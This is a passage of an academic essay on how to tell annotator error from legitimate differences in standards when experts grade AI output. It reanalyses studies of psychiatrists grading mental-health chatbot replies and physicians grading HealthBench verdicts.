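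Roger White argues against permissivism in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose the evidence in a trial makes it rational to believe that the defendant is guilty and equally rational to believe that he is innocent. Then a juror who took a pill that gave her one of the two beliefs at random would seem to have as good a chance of a true belief as if she had weighed the evidence carefully. That is absurd, so White concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

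In *Permission to Believe* (2014), Miriam Schoenfield answers that people can have different epistemic standards, meaning different ways of getting from evidence to beliefs. A juror who follows her own standards has reason to prefer them to the pill, because she thinks they tend to lead to the truth and the pill is right only by chance. Another juror can think the same about different standards. On this view, two people can rationally reach different conclusions, but neither should treat their conclusion as arbitrary.

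Schoenfield's reply is a good defence of an expert who keeps her own view after learning that a colleague disagrees, but it is much less help to a developer who has received grades from both. The developer may not share either expert's standards, so each expert's trust in her own gives the developer no reason to prefer one grade. Also, if one expert thinks that a drug works and another thinks that it doesn't, one of them is wrong, even though both may have reasoned well. For factual questions like this, permissivism is compatible with pooling the experts' opinions.

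But perspectivists don't need to win this dispute to defend D and E, because D and E have the same beliefs about the two reports. White's argument concerns what to believe on given evidence, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy should count. Someone who thinks only one of them can be right has to argue separately that there is a single correct set of weights.

### Objections to perspectivism

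Perspectivism can make it too easy to excuse bad work. A grader who skims a report and misses an invented citation could call the result a perspective. Some perspectivist writing encourages this by criticizing the search for one right answer much more than careless labels. Some disagreement is technical noise, but Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven conferences, write that the usual approach rests on a "positivistic fallacy" that treats disagreement as technical noise. Kraus and Kroll (2025) also want to preserve real differences of opinion, but in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* they object to treating all labels as equally valid, because every set of labels contains mistakes.

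Valette (2024) writes in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* that annotation is often tedious, solitary and badly paid, so a difference between two labels may show only that one annotator was tired. He adds that the risk of variation grows when researchers ask for many fine-grained labels. Experts usually have better conditions than crowd workers, but they can get tired too, for example when checking the fortieth citation in an AI-written report.

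Perspectivists mostly accept that some disagreement is error. Cabitza and colleagues say that some divergent labels may come from errors, inattention or negligence, and they want methods that can separate these from real differences. Xu and Jurgens include poor working conditions among the causes of disagreement, and cite a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time. Fleisig and colleagues suggest identifying unreliable annotators by checking whether they agree with their own earlier labels, instead of removing those who disagree with everyone else. They also describe control items on which nobody could reasonably disagree. Checks like these let a project drop a careless grader and keep a careful one who is in the minority. Without them, the project has little basis for treating disagreement as a signal.

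Valette's other objection is harder to answer. He says that perspectivists confuse sincerity with truth. An annotator can label a text sincerely and still be wrong about it. He prefers the philosopher Michel Bitbol's idea of objectivity, which is attending to the part of an experience that people can share.

Kuhn's distinction between judgments and matters of taste offers something like an answer. Someone who says "I liked it" about a film is reporting a taste, and there isn't much to argue about. Someone who calls the film a potboiler is making a judgment, and other people can ask for reasons and dispute them. Expert grades should be judgments in this sense. The clinician who gave sleep variability a 1 pointed to the sleep questions in the depression questionnaire. Anyone can check that, so the grade rests on more than the clinician's sincerity. If the clinician had only disliked the marker,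 the other eleven would have had nothing to examine. A perspectivist can meet much of Valette's objection by asking graders for reasons, although this takes longer and people can invent reasons afterwards.

Even a standard with clear reasons behind it can be a bad one. A grader who adds a point for every thousand words is consistent, but the grades are useless as a measure of quality. Critics of Kuhn raise a similar worry about his five criteria. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, John Norton objects to calling them "values" because two people can legitimately hold contradictory values, so the word wrongly suggests that scientists choose their criteria as they please. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, says that Kuhn gives the values no grounding in knowledge, whereas Sankey holds that a norm of scientific method has to be a reliable way of reaching the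 truth.

I think the critics are right that agreement among scientists isn't enough to justify a criterion. But experts can still weigh the same criteria differently. Sankey himself says that scientists need judgment to decide which norms are relevant and how much each one matters. Reliability rules out grading by word count, since length is a poor guide to whether a report is true, but it doesn't settle whether D's 70% weight for accuracy is better than E's 40%. A defensible standard therefore has to use criteria worth caring about, and more than one set of weights may pass that test.

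Someone has to decide which differences are acceptable. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which annotators could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They complain that perspectivists often don't state such limits or say whose views should count. It would be unreasonable to ask people with no medical training to label medical data, while everyone in a community should have a say in its norms. They describe a spectrum from "expert-driven" to "democratic" practices, and want researchers to choose a point on it openly. Even researchers who keep every label have already made a choice by deciding whom to ask.

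Finally, some tasks need one rule. A court or a journal may reasonably want the same decision whoever makes it, and some datasets exist to teach a model a particular policy. Perspectivists can answer that a rule may produce agreement without measuring the right thing. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who worked hard to get high agreement when classifying television programmes by violence, and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Aroyo and Welty give a similar example from an annotation guide that told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the nation's capital counts as placing her there.

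These stories show that some rules are bad, but that isn't a reason to have no rule. The people who choose the rule should first look at how competent graders differ, because they couldn't see from an average what they were giving up. Sometimes they may not have to give up anything. Fleisig and colleagues imagine one annotator who wants an answer without discrimination and another who wants a concise one. A single answer could satisfy both. Likewise, a report that scored 9 for accuracy and 9 for originality would please D and E equally. A developer who kept D's and E's reasons would know that X needs more originality and Y needs better fact-checking, which the averages of 7.2 and 7.35 don't show.

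## How can a difference in standards be told from error?

Supporters of averaging and perspectivists both accept that some disagreement is error, so both need a way to tell error from a difference in standards. We can call a grade an error if the grader would take it back after a second careful look, knowing the relevant facts, and say it reflects a standard if the grader would stand by it. Six tests can help tell the two apart, but most need information that ordinary grading doesn't collect, such as a second grade or a written reason.

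### Grading the same items again

The simplest test is to have graders grade the same items again after some weeks, in a new order and without seeing their earlier grades. A grade that changes was at least partly due to chance, while one that stays the same may reflect the grader's standard.

Suppose two graders hold the same pass-or-fail standard, and each independently slips on a share *e* of the reports. They disagree when one slips and the other doesn't, which happens on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the reports. If each grades the reports again, they also contradict their own earlier verdicts on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of them. So if graders disagree with each other no more often than with themselves, slips alone can explain the disagreement. At the 25% rate of self-contradiction that Xu and Jurgens cite for four language tasks, people with identical standards would disagree a quarter of the time.

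An expert's own scores can also change over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, and then to score some of them again about three months later. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. These percentages are all multiples of an eighth, so they could describe as few as eight scores. No score moved by more than a point, so changes of this size couldn't explain a three-point gap between two experts on the same proposal.

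Regrading is better at finding slips than at confirming that graders hold different standards, because people can repeat a mistake. A grader who never checks citations will pass a report with invented citations every time they grade it. Graders may also remember their earlier verdicts, which makes them look more consistent than they are. And a changed grade isn't always a slip, since experts sometimes reconsider their criteria, as Lin and colleagues point out.

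### Modelling overlapping grades

If several graders grade the same items, preferably more than once, a statistical model can estimate how much of the variation in grades comes from the graders' strictness, from the items and from particular graders' reactions to particular items. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fitted such a model to the dataset from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Four annotators had labelled 500 pairs of statements according to whether the second statement follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They had also explained their labels, and later judged whether each explanation made sense.

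Chew and colleagues estimated how a judge's chance of accepting a label depended on the item, the label's writer, the judge, and the pairing of writer and judge. If everyone struggles with the same items, most of the variation comes from the items, which is consistent with each having one right answer that is sometimes hard to find. If certain people consistently accept each other's labels and reject other people's, they probably understand the task differently from the others.

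The estimated variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for combinations and 0.02 for writers. With a judge variance of 1.16, an average judge would accept a typical label about 91% of the time, a judge one standard deviation stricter about 76%, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient about 97%. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual standards describe this dataset better than a single truth does.

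The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. In the paper's ideal case of individual standards, the variances for writers and for combinations are both far larger than the variance for items, but here they are far smaller. Only the judges' variance is larger than the variance for items, and it mostly reflects strictness, which could be a higher standard or just a habit of saying no. It is also estimated from four people. In four of the sixteen combinations, an annotator judges their own labels, so a preference for one's own work would look like a shared interpretation.

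Even a clear pattern wouldn't prove that the annotators hold different standards. Two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut, such as going by the words the statements have in common, or because they learned from the same examples. A group that disagrees with the others may just know more. Chew and colleagues raise these possibilities themselves and call such results "evidence toward, not a proof of" legitimate variation.

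### Tightening the instructions

Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot and asking whether the disagreements would disappear if the task were clearer. They expect the answer to depend on what people are labelling. How often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so clear instructions should remove nearly all disagreement. What an image shows can be ambiguous even with good guidelines. Whether a text is sexist depends on people's experiences and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll think no set of definitions could cover it completely without departing from how people understand the word.

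On this reasoning, disagreement that disappears was a problem with the task, and disagreement that remains may reflect different standards. But disagreement can fall for several reasons, and the fall looks the same in each case. Suppose a developer tells graders to fail any report with an invented citation, and they then disagree half as often. Perhaps the lenient graders hadn't been checking citations, which is an error. Perhaps they had checked but thought one invented citation among sixty was forgivable, which is a standard they have now set aside because they were told to. Or perhaps nobody had known whether citations were part of the job.

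A developer can separate these causes better by tightening the instructions in two steps. The graders first regrade with a list of the invented citations, but no advice on what to do about them. They then regrade with the rule as well. If a split disappears once both graders have the list, one of them had probably missed an invented citation. If it disappears only with the rule, they probably had different standards or had filled a gap in the instructions differently. Another group regrades with neither, to show how much grades change anyway.

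Disagreement that remains after both steps may still come from an unclear rule or a careless grader rather than from different standards. Agreement also doesn't prove that the rule is good.

### Judging the reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed VariErr to separate errors from legitimate variation. Four annotators, mostly master's students in computational linguistics, labeled items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They gave each item one or more labels and explained each label in one sentence, producing 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explained labels for every item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. This gave 7,732 judgments.

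A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. In one item, the first statement says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. The only annotator who labeled this a contradiction did so because the text says cents and not dollars, but later rejected that explanation. The label therefore counts as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

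Annotators stood by 89% of their explained labels. Removing the errors raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and the average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. So many items still had more than one label that somebody was prepared to defend. (This isn't typical of the task, since all the items had divided people before.)

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried keeping only the labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, which raised alpha to 0.69. But removing unpopular labels would usually raise agreement whether or not they were mistakes, and unpopularity was a weak sign of error. A hundred crowd workers had previously labelled the same items. Of the 100 labels least popular with them, only 35 were later judged to be errors by the annotators who had assigned them, compared with about 15 for a random selection. Selecting labels by the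 other annotators' judgments worked better, but still caught only 47 errors. Discarding either set as mistakes would have mostly removed labels that the annotators who assigned them still defended.

The test depends on annotators being willing to admit mistakes. In the analysis by Chew and colleagues, an average annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, but the rates one standard deviation below and above that were about 2% and 21%. Some annotators may have made more mistakes than others, or judged themselves more harshly. Annotators also saw everyone else's explanations while judging their own, so some may have withdrawn a label because no one else had given it.

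The reason an expert gives may not be the real one, either. Lin and colleagues asked experts to describe their scoring criteria and used the descriptions to adjust a language model meant to imitate each expert. Adding the criteria to the expert's background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words, or that they rationalized their scores afterwards. The model was fairly small, so it may also have used good descriptions poorly. Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced the risk of rationalization by collecting each explanation together with its label.

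### Letting graders argue

Graders can also discuss their reasons with each other. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks. Some decided whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, and others whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. Workers who disagreed discussed the case in groups of three with one dissenter, using pseudonyms in two rounds of text chat. Each then chose a final label, or "irresolvable", without seeing the others' choices. Some workers dropped out, leaving 308 groups, 102 of them with only two members.

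The results only partly fit the simplest reading, which is that argument corrects errors and leaves differences in standards alone. In support of it, groups were less likely to agree on a label if their members blamed the dispute on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or the subjective nature of the case. But the members named these causes after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it. Against this reading, disputes about sarcasm, which has no official definition, weren't significantly harder to resolve than disputes about places, for which workers had one.

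People can also converge without anyone correcting a mistake. Groups resolved more cases when some members wrote much more than others, perhaps because the talkative members had noticed the decisive detail or because the others gave up. The workers also had a financial reason to agree. They earned $1 per stage and could get another $0.50 for each case in which the whole group gave the correct answer. "Irresolvable" could be the correct answer, but few cases had an expert answer, and in the end every group that agreed on a label got the bonus.

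Experts may reach agreement even more readily. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three certified sleep technologists independently assign sleep stages to 1,920 half-minute stretches of recordings. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the stretches. They then discussed 30 of the disputed cases face to face, with no time limit and the option of declaring a case irresolvable, and reached unanimous decisions on all 30.

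One technologist's original labels matched these decisions hardly better than chance (a kappa of 0.02), while the other two had kappas of 0.63 and 0.50. Some imbalance is unavoidable, because three people who disagree can't all have started with the final answer. But across the whole dataset, this technologist agreed with the other two about as well as they agreed with each other, so the low kappa doesn't mean the technologist was generally poor at the job.

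The technologists' reasons suggest that their disagreements had more than one cause. Sometimes they had scaled the display differently, so the same signals looked different. Comparing screens is a good way to correct that. At other times a stretch contained two sleep stages, and they disagreed about which was dominant because they could record only one. In a close case, either choice might be defensible, and a unanimous decision may just mean that someone stopped objecting.

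A later round of private regrading could show whether graders had corrected an error or merely conformed, especially if it included new cases of the same kind. Graders who learned something in the discussion will apply it to the new cases, while those who only gave in will probably return to their old verdicts. Neither study had such a round.

### Marking every reasonable verdict

All these tests start from one verdict per grader, but a grader may think either verdict is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare forced choice, where people have to pick one option, with response sets, where they mark every option they find reasonable. If two graders give different verdicts under forced choice but each marks both "pass" and "fail" in their response set, the report is borderline and they don't really disagree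 about it. If each marks only their own verdict, they do disagree, although the cause could still be an error or a difference in standards.

Forced choice hides this difference. The share of graders who pass a report is:

share who pass it = share who accept only a pass + (share who accept either × how often they choose a pass)

Suppose half the graders pass a report and half fail it. They may seriously disagree, with half accepting only a pass and half only a fail. Or they may all accept either verdict and choose at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if nobody makes mistakes, we can recover the set of verdicts each grader finds acceptable from forced choices only if the task has an option for each possible set. For pass-or-fail grading, adding the option "either is reasonable" would meet this condition.

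The lost information also matters to developers who choose an AI judge by how well it agrees with human graders. Suppose people and two AI judges grade the same 100 reports, and the people choose "fail" whenever they find both verdicts reasonable.

| Reports | Verdicts that people find reasonable | Human forced choice | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Pass only | Pass | 40 pass | 30 pass, 10 fail |
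| 30 | Fail only | Fail | 30 fail | 5 pass, 25 fail |
| 30 | Either | Fail | 30 pass | 30 fail |

X never gives a verdict that people would find unreasonable, while Y does so 15 times. Y matches the human choices on more reports, 85 to X's 70, only because X resolves borderline cases the opposite way from the human graders.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect by having five language models, all now outdated, judge online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Each rater had to choose one label, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then considered a filter that blocks a comment if at least half of the raters would accept "toxic". When the assumed share was 30%, Claude Sonnet 3.5, the judge that agreed best with the majority labels, made the right blocking decision on 55% of comments,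 while Mistral Small did so on 84%. Choosing the judge by its agreement with majority labels, as is usual, therefore led to about a third fewer correct decisions than choosing Mistral Small.

Measures based on response sets aren't always better. When the assumed share was zero, one such measure favoured Mistral Small, which then made the right decision on only 6% of comments, compared with 61% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The best judge depended on this share, which nobody had measured, but developers could measure it by asking raters for response sets. But raters might mark both options to avoid a hard decision, so it's worth checking whether they mark the same options again later.

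### Ten disputed reports

Suppose M and N grade the same 40 AI-written medical reports and give a one-sentence reason for each verdict. They agree on 30. M passes the other ten and N fails them.

Six weeks later, both graders regrade all 40 blind. Three of the ten splits disappear because one grader reverses. Eight of their 80 verdicts change, about what we would expect if each grader slipped 5% of the time. At that rate, a grader would make the same slip twice on only about one verdict in 400, so slips can hardly explain the seven remaining splits.

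Next, the organisers give both graders a list of invented citations. M, who hadn't checked the sources either time, now fails two of the seven. M's earlier passes on those two were errors, even though M had repeated them. N failed the other five because their summaries exaggerate how well a treatment works. The organisers add a rule that a summary has to be accurate on its own. M now fails four of those five and still passes one, while N fails all five.

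The rule has settled four disagreements without showing that M had made a mistake, so M and N now judge the reasons they both wrote at the start, shown unsigned and in random order. On the last report, N realizes that the summary was accurate and that N had misread a percentage, so N withdraws the reason. On the other four, M still thinks a report can pass if its main text gives the right figure, while N still thinks it should fail because many readers stop at the summary. Each accepts that the other's reason makes sense.

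So six of the ten splits came from errors, and four from a difference in standards. On those four, M and N have shown that their standards are stable and that they can explain them, but this doesn't make either standard justified. The grader who adds a point for every thousand words could pass the same tests. Which standard is better depends partly on how many people read past the summary of a medical report, and the organisers can't learn that from the grades.

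## What has been found when experts grade AI answers?

Researchers who collect expert grades of AI output rarely run any of these tests. But two studies from 2026 offer different explanations for why experts disagree, and each study's data support only part of its conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues conclude that three psychiatrists disagreed because each worked from a different clinical philosophy. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) conclude that it hardly matters which physician grades, and that missing information is the most promising cause to fix.

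### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Each message invited a particular kind of harmful reply, such as one that supports suicidal thoughts or goes along with a delusion. Four chatbots (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered all 90 messages, producing 360 replies.

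Three certified psychiatrists, called A, B and C, graded every reply without knowing which chatbot had written it. They used eight five-point scales, two for potential harm and six for quality, with a written description of every level. Before they started, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, grading practice replies and discussing where they differed.

They still agreed poorly. The absolute-agreement ICC for a single psychiatrist ran from 0.087 for "boundaries" to 0.295 for active listening, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. The boundaries factor covers whether a reply makes a chatbot's limits clear and recommends professional help when the user needs it. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on it, while A spread grades over 3, 4 and 5.

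Jafari and colleagues also measured how far, on average, the three grades for a reply were from their mean. This distance is 0.44 for grades of 4, 4 and 3, and 0.67 for grades of 5, 4 and 3. Across all eight factors, it averaged 0.598 for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those about self-harm, but only 0.461 for those about ADHD. They find this paradoxical, since the rules for handling suicide risk are clearer than those for ADHD.

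After the grading, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and usually passed one that avoided harm even if it did little to help. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that someone who got a safe but cold reply would close the chat and not try again. C stressed cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about its user. The researchers consider all three outlooks legitimate in psychiatry. They conclude that the disagreement is principled and that neither more calibration nor averaging can resolve it.

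### Did the psychiatrists disagree on principle?

Part of the case for principled disagreement is that C's grades were coherent. According to Jafari and colleagues, C thought the replies were more harmful and less helpful than the other two graders did. They base the claim about harm on C's average grades for severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78, which are the highest of the three graders. They say in their results section that higher grades on these factors mean more harm.

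The rubric in their appendix uses the opposite scale. A severity grade of 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. A likelihood grade of 1 means the user is almost certain to act on the harmful content, and a 5 means the reply has no harmful content or clearly discourages acting on it. The methods section also says that 5 is the best grade on every factor, and the psychiatrists saw the rubric beside each reply. If 5 had meant the most harm, all three would have rated a typical reply from a leading chatbot as seriously dangerous. The appendix is almost certainly right, so C considered the replies safer than the other two psychiatrists did.

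| Factor (5 is best) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |

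C's grades could still be coherent, since someone can think a reply is harmless but also cold and missing a disclaimer. But Jafari and colleagues describe a different outlook for C, and the other two outlooks don't predict the harm grades well either. B, who prioritized keeping users engaged, saw the most harm, and A, who put safety first, was in the middle. We could invent an explanation for this order, but we could do the same for any other, so the order is weak evidence for the three philosophies.

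The table shows that the psychiatrists differed in more than general strictness, because C was the most lenient on harm and by far the strictest on boundaries.

The best evidence that the experts had different standards comes from their grades for boundaries. C told the interviewers that a high grade required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that only a few replies did. A thought it was enough for the reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. C's rule explains why C gave 332 replies the same low grade, a 2, which carelessness wouldn't produce. It's easy to check whether C followed the rule, because Jafari and colleagues have released the replies. If C did, the explicit reminders should be concentrated among the 28 replies that didn't get a 2.

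Some of their other evidence adds much less. They point out that of the 170 replies A gave a 4 on boundaries, C gave 163 (96%) a 2. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all the replies, so we'd expect about 157 of the 170 even if C's grades were unrelated to A's. They also cite the negative alpha for boundaries (−0.203), but a difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha.

Differences in strictness account for most of the psychiatrists' disagreement on boundaries. If each psychiatrist had given every reply their own average grade (3.82, 3.54 and 2.13), the average distance from the mean would have been 0.69. The actual distance, averaged over the four chatbots, was 0.77. So the psychiatrists disagreed mostly about how good the replies were in general, and less about which replies were better. For severity of harm, the same calculation gives 0.27 out of 0.48, so different reactions to particular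 replies could explain a larger share of the disagreement.

The rubric may have caused part of the gap on boundaries. Level 2 is for replies that have no disclaimer and also overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans. Level 4 is for replies that state the chatbot's role clearly and recommend professional care when the user needs it. A reply that has no disclaimer but recommends a doctor and doesn't diagnose anything partly fits both levels. C focused on the missing disclaimer and A on the recommendation. Jafari and colleagues say that C's grades came from a view about what AI must disclaim, not from confusion about the rubric, and C's interview supports this. But the rubric could still be unclear even if C sincerely holds that view.

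They could have separated the two by asking two questions, whether the reply says that the chatbot isn't a professional and whether it recommends professional help. A and C would probably have agreed on both answers for nearly every reply. They would still have disagreed over how much a missing disclaimer matters, which is the difference in standards that interests Jafari and colleagues.

B's grades for empathy and for boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, although the rubric defines empathy by warmth and boundaries by disclaimers. The correlation was 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C, though C's could hardly have been high because C's boundaries grades barely varied. Jafari and colleagues take these differences to mean that the psychiatrists had different ideas of how the factors are related. B could also have formed one overall impression and given similar grades for everything, which is a well-known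 source of error in grading. The grades for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the psychiatrists didn't really treat those as separate questions either.

The finding about suicide and self-harm is less secure than the paper's summary suggests. Replies that reinforce hallucinations had the most disagreement, at 0.602, slightly above suicidal thoughts. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD has a p-value of 0.022, but ADHD had the least disagreement of the ten types. Ten types make 45 pairs, and we'd expect about one of those pairs to reach that p-value even if the types didn't differ. Severe cases did divide the psychiatrists most (0.552, against 0.512 for mild cases and 0.497 for moderate ones), so there may well be a real effect. It would be small, and it might come partly from ADHD replies having fewer ways to go badly wrong, which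 leaves graders little to disagree about.

The low ICCs also depend on how much the replies differed. All came from capable chatbots, and the average harm grades were near the top of the scale. Jafari and colleagues interpret their pooled ICC of 0.269 to mean that 27% of the variance reflects true differences between replies. That is correct for these 360 replies, but adding some terrible ones would have raised the ICC without any change in how the psychiatrists graded.

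No psychiatrist graded a reply twice, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. This matters little for C's grades on boundaries, since making the same judgment 332 times is already good evidence of a stable rule. It matters much more for severity of harm, where we can't tell how many differences would have disappeared if the psychiatrists had graded the same replies again a month later. The interviews don't resolve this, because they came after all the grading, and a psychiatrist's general philosophy doesn't explain why one reply got a 3. So the study shows a real difference in standards on one factor and disagreement of mostly unknown cause on the other seven.

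### 186 physicians and 60,896 verdicts

Borgohain and Mariathas had far more graders but fewer per item. They analysed HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical AI systems, in which physicians judge whether an AI reply meets a written criterion. The dataset has 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. The 34 criteria cover matters such as emergency referrals and asking the user for missing context. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases. The physicians judged the criterion met in 77% of verdicts, and they disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases.

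Their main model explains each verdict by the physician's strictness and the criterion. Physicians account for 2.4% of the variance, criteria for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%. The 2.4% is small but not negligible, since it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. If a typical physician says "met" 77% of the time, a fairly strict one would say it about 70% of the time and a fairly lenient one about 84%. Removing the votes of seven unusually inconsistent or extreme physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few bad graders don't explain the splits.

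The 81.8% includes more than disagreement, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case. They call this share the "case-level residual" and treat it as pattern noise and occasion noise, which would make it all disagreement. But suppose two physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and that another fails it. The verdicts differ because the replies differ. The model's physician and criterion terms can't account for that difference, so it ends up in the residual along with the real disagreements.

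We can estimate how much of the residual is disagreement. Count "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. If two physicians split on a case, their verdicts have a variance of 0.5, and if they agree, the variance is 0. The average variance within a case is therefore about half the split rate:

0.225 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.113

The total variance is 0.181, so disagreement makes up about 62% of it. This estimate is slightly too high because a few cases have more than two graders. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 60%.

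| Source of variance | Original analysis | With the residual divided |
|---|---|---|
| Physician strictness | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Agreed differences between replies | part of the residual | about 22% |
| Different verdicts on the same case, beyond strictness | part of the residual | about 60% |
| Residual | 81.8% | none |

So roughly a quarter of the "residual" is what grading is supposed to find. Borgohain and Mariathas are still right that disagreement is large and that physicians' general strictness explains little of it. The 60% combines slips, ambiguous replies and differences in how physicians react to particular replies, which can't be separated using the data.

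The 2.4% also misses differences that cancel out in an overall measure of strictness, as when a physician is strict about emergency referrals but lenient about asking for context. Borgohain and Mariathas mention, among the limitations, that the criterion's share of the variance fell by half when they added a term for each pairing of physician and criterion. If that half went to the new term, about 8% of the variance comes from physicians applying particular criteria differently. Together with strictness, lasting differences between physicians would then account for about 10% of all the variance, or a sixth of the disagreement. Some of that could come from physicians having graded different replies. It is still more than three times the figure in the paper's summary, and we'd expect differences of this kind if physicians held different standards.

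### Missing context and medical ambiguity

The study's most useful result comes from 711 of the users' questions. A separate group of physicians had agreed on whether each of these questions involved uncertainty and whether more information could reduce it. Borgohain and Mariathas compared split rates across the 8,526 cases based on these questions.

| Kind of question | Cases | Split rate |
|---|---|---|
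| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only uncertainty that more information can't reduce | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some uncertainty that more information could reduce | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording raised the odds that graders would disagree by a factor of 2.55. Medical ambiguity that even a complete account of the patient wouldn't resolve had almost no effect (a factor of 1.01, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

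Borgohain and Mariathas play down their finding because the kind of question explains only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, but that measure understates the effect. Whether a particular case splits is largely chance, so even a feature that doubles the probability of a split can't predict individual cases well. Counting splits is more informative. The three rates work out to about 1,640 splits. If the cases with missing information had split only 13.2% of the time, there would have been about 500 fewer, a reduction of nearly a third.

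That is probably an upper limit on what clearer questions would achieve, because the comparison doesn't adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying. They may have graded replies to incomplete questions mainly on whether the chatbot had asked for more information. If that criterion is hard to apply, it could be causing some of the splits. HealthBench's criteria on seeking context did have the highest split rate of its seven groups, at 30.0%. An experiment in which physicians graded replies to the same questions with and without the missing facts would settle this.

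Experts didn't disagree more when the medicine was uncertain, but this null result is only weak evidence against perspectivism because it doesn't show much about whether physicians weigh the qualities of a reply differently. When nobody knows which of two treatments is better, a good reply says so, and two physicians can easily agree that it did. They could still disagree about whether a reply to a clear question was too blunt.

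The two studies come closest to agreeing about missing context. B, one of the psychiatrists, said that grading a reply meant imagining who would receive it, and that "I might imagine a different person than you do." C made a similar point about not knowing how isolated a user was or whom they could consult. If B pictures someone with a therapist and A pictures someone without one, they can share a standard and still grade the same reply differently. Some of what Jafari and colleagues describe as clinical philosophy may come from the three psychiatrists picturing the patients they usually see.

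Most of the other features Borgohain and Mariathas tried did little to explain when physicians split. Physicians split slightly more on criteria with evaluative wording, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variation in splits. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians split. A model given numerical representations of the full text of the question, reply and criterion predicted splits no better than chance. This could happen if most splits were slips, but also if physicians disagreed over details too fine for the model to pick up.

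### Why do the two studies differ?

Agreement differs less between the two studies than their conclusions suggest. Pairs of HealthBench physicians split on 22.5% of cases. With a pass rate of 77%, they would have split on 35% if their verdicts were unrelated, so kappa is about 0.36. The psychiatrists' ICCs were at most 0.295. Kappa and ICC are different measures, but both show only modest agreement between single graders. The studies differ mainly in how much of the disagreement seems to come from particular graders.

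One reason is that the studies assigned graders differently. All three psychiatrists graded all 360 replies, so their average grades are easy to compare, and one person with an unusual rule greatly affects the result. In a pool of 186 physicians, an unusual minority could go unnoticed. If a tenth of them said "met" 22 percentage points less often than the rest, that alone would produce the 2.4% share for physicians. With only two graders on most cases, Borgohain and Mariathas also can't see whether the same physicians repeatedly take the same side. Jafari and colleagues had only three graders, so they can't tell whether C's rule about disclaimers is common among psychiatrists or nearly unique to C.

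The grading format matters too, though probably less than what the graders have to judge. A psychiatrist using a five-point scale can lower every grade by a point, but a strict physician with only two options changes a verdict only in borderline cases. However, several other studies show that scales can produce high agreement and that more specific criteria don't guarantee it.

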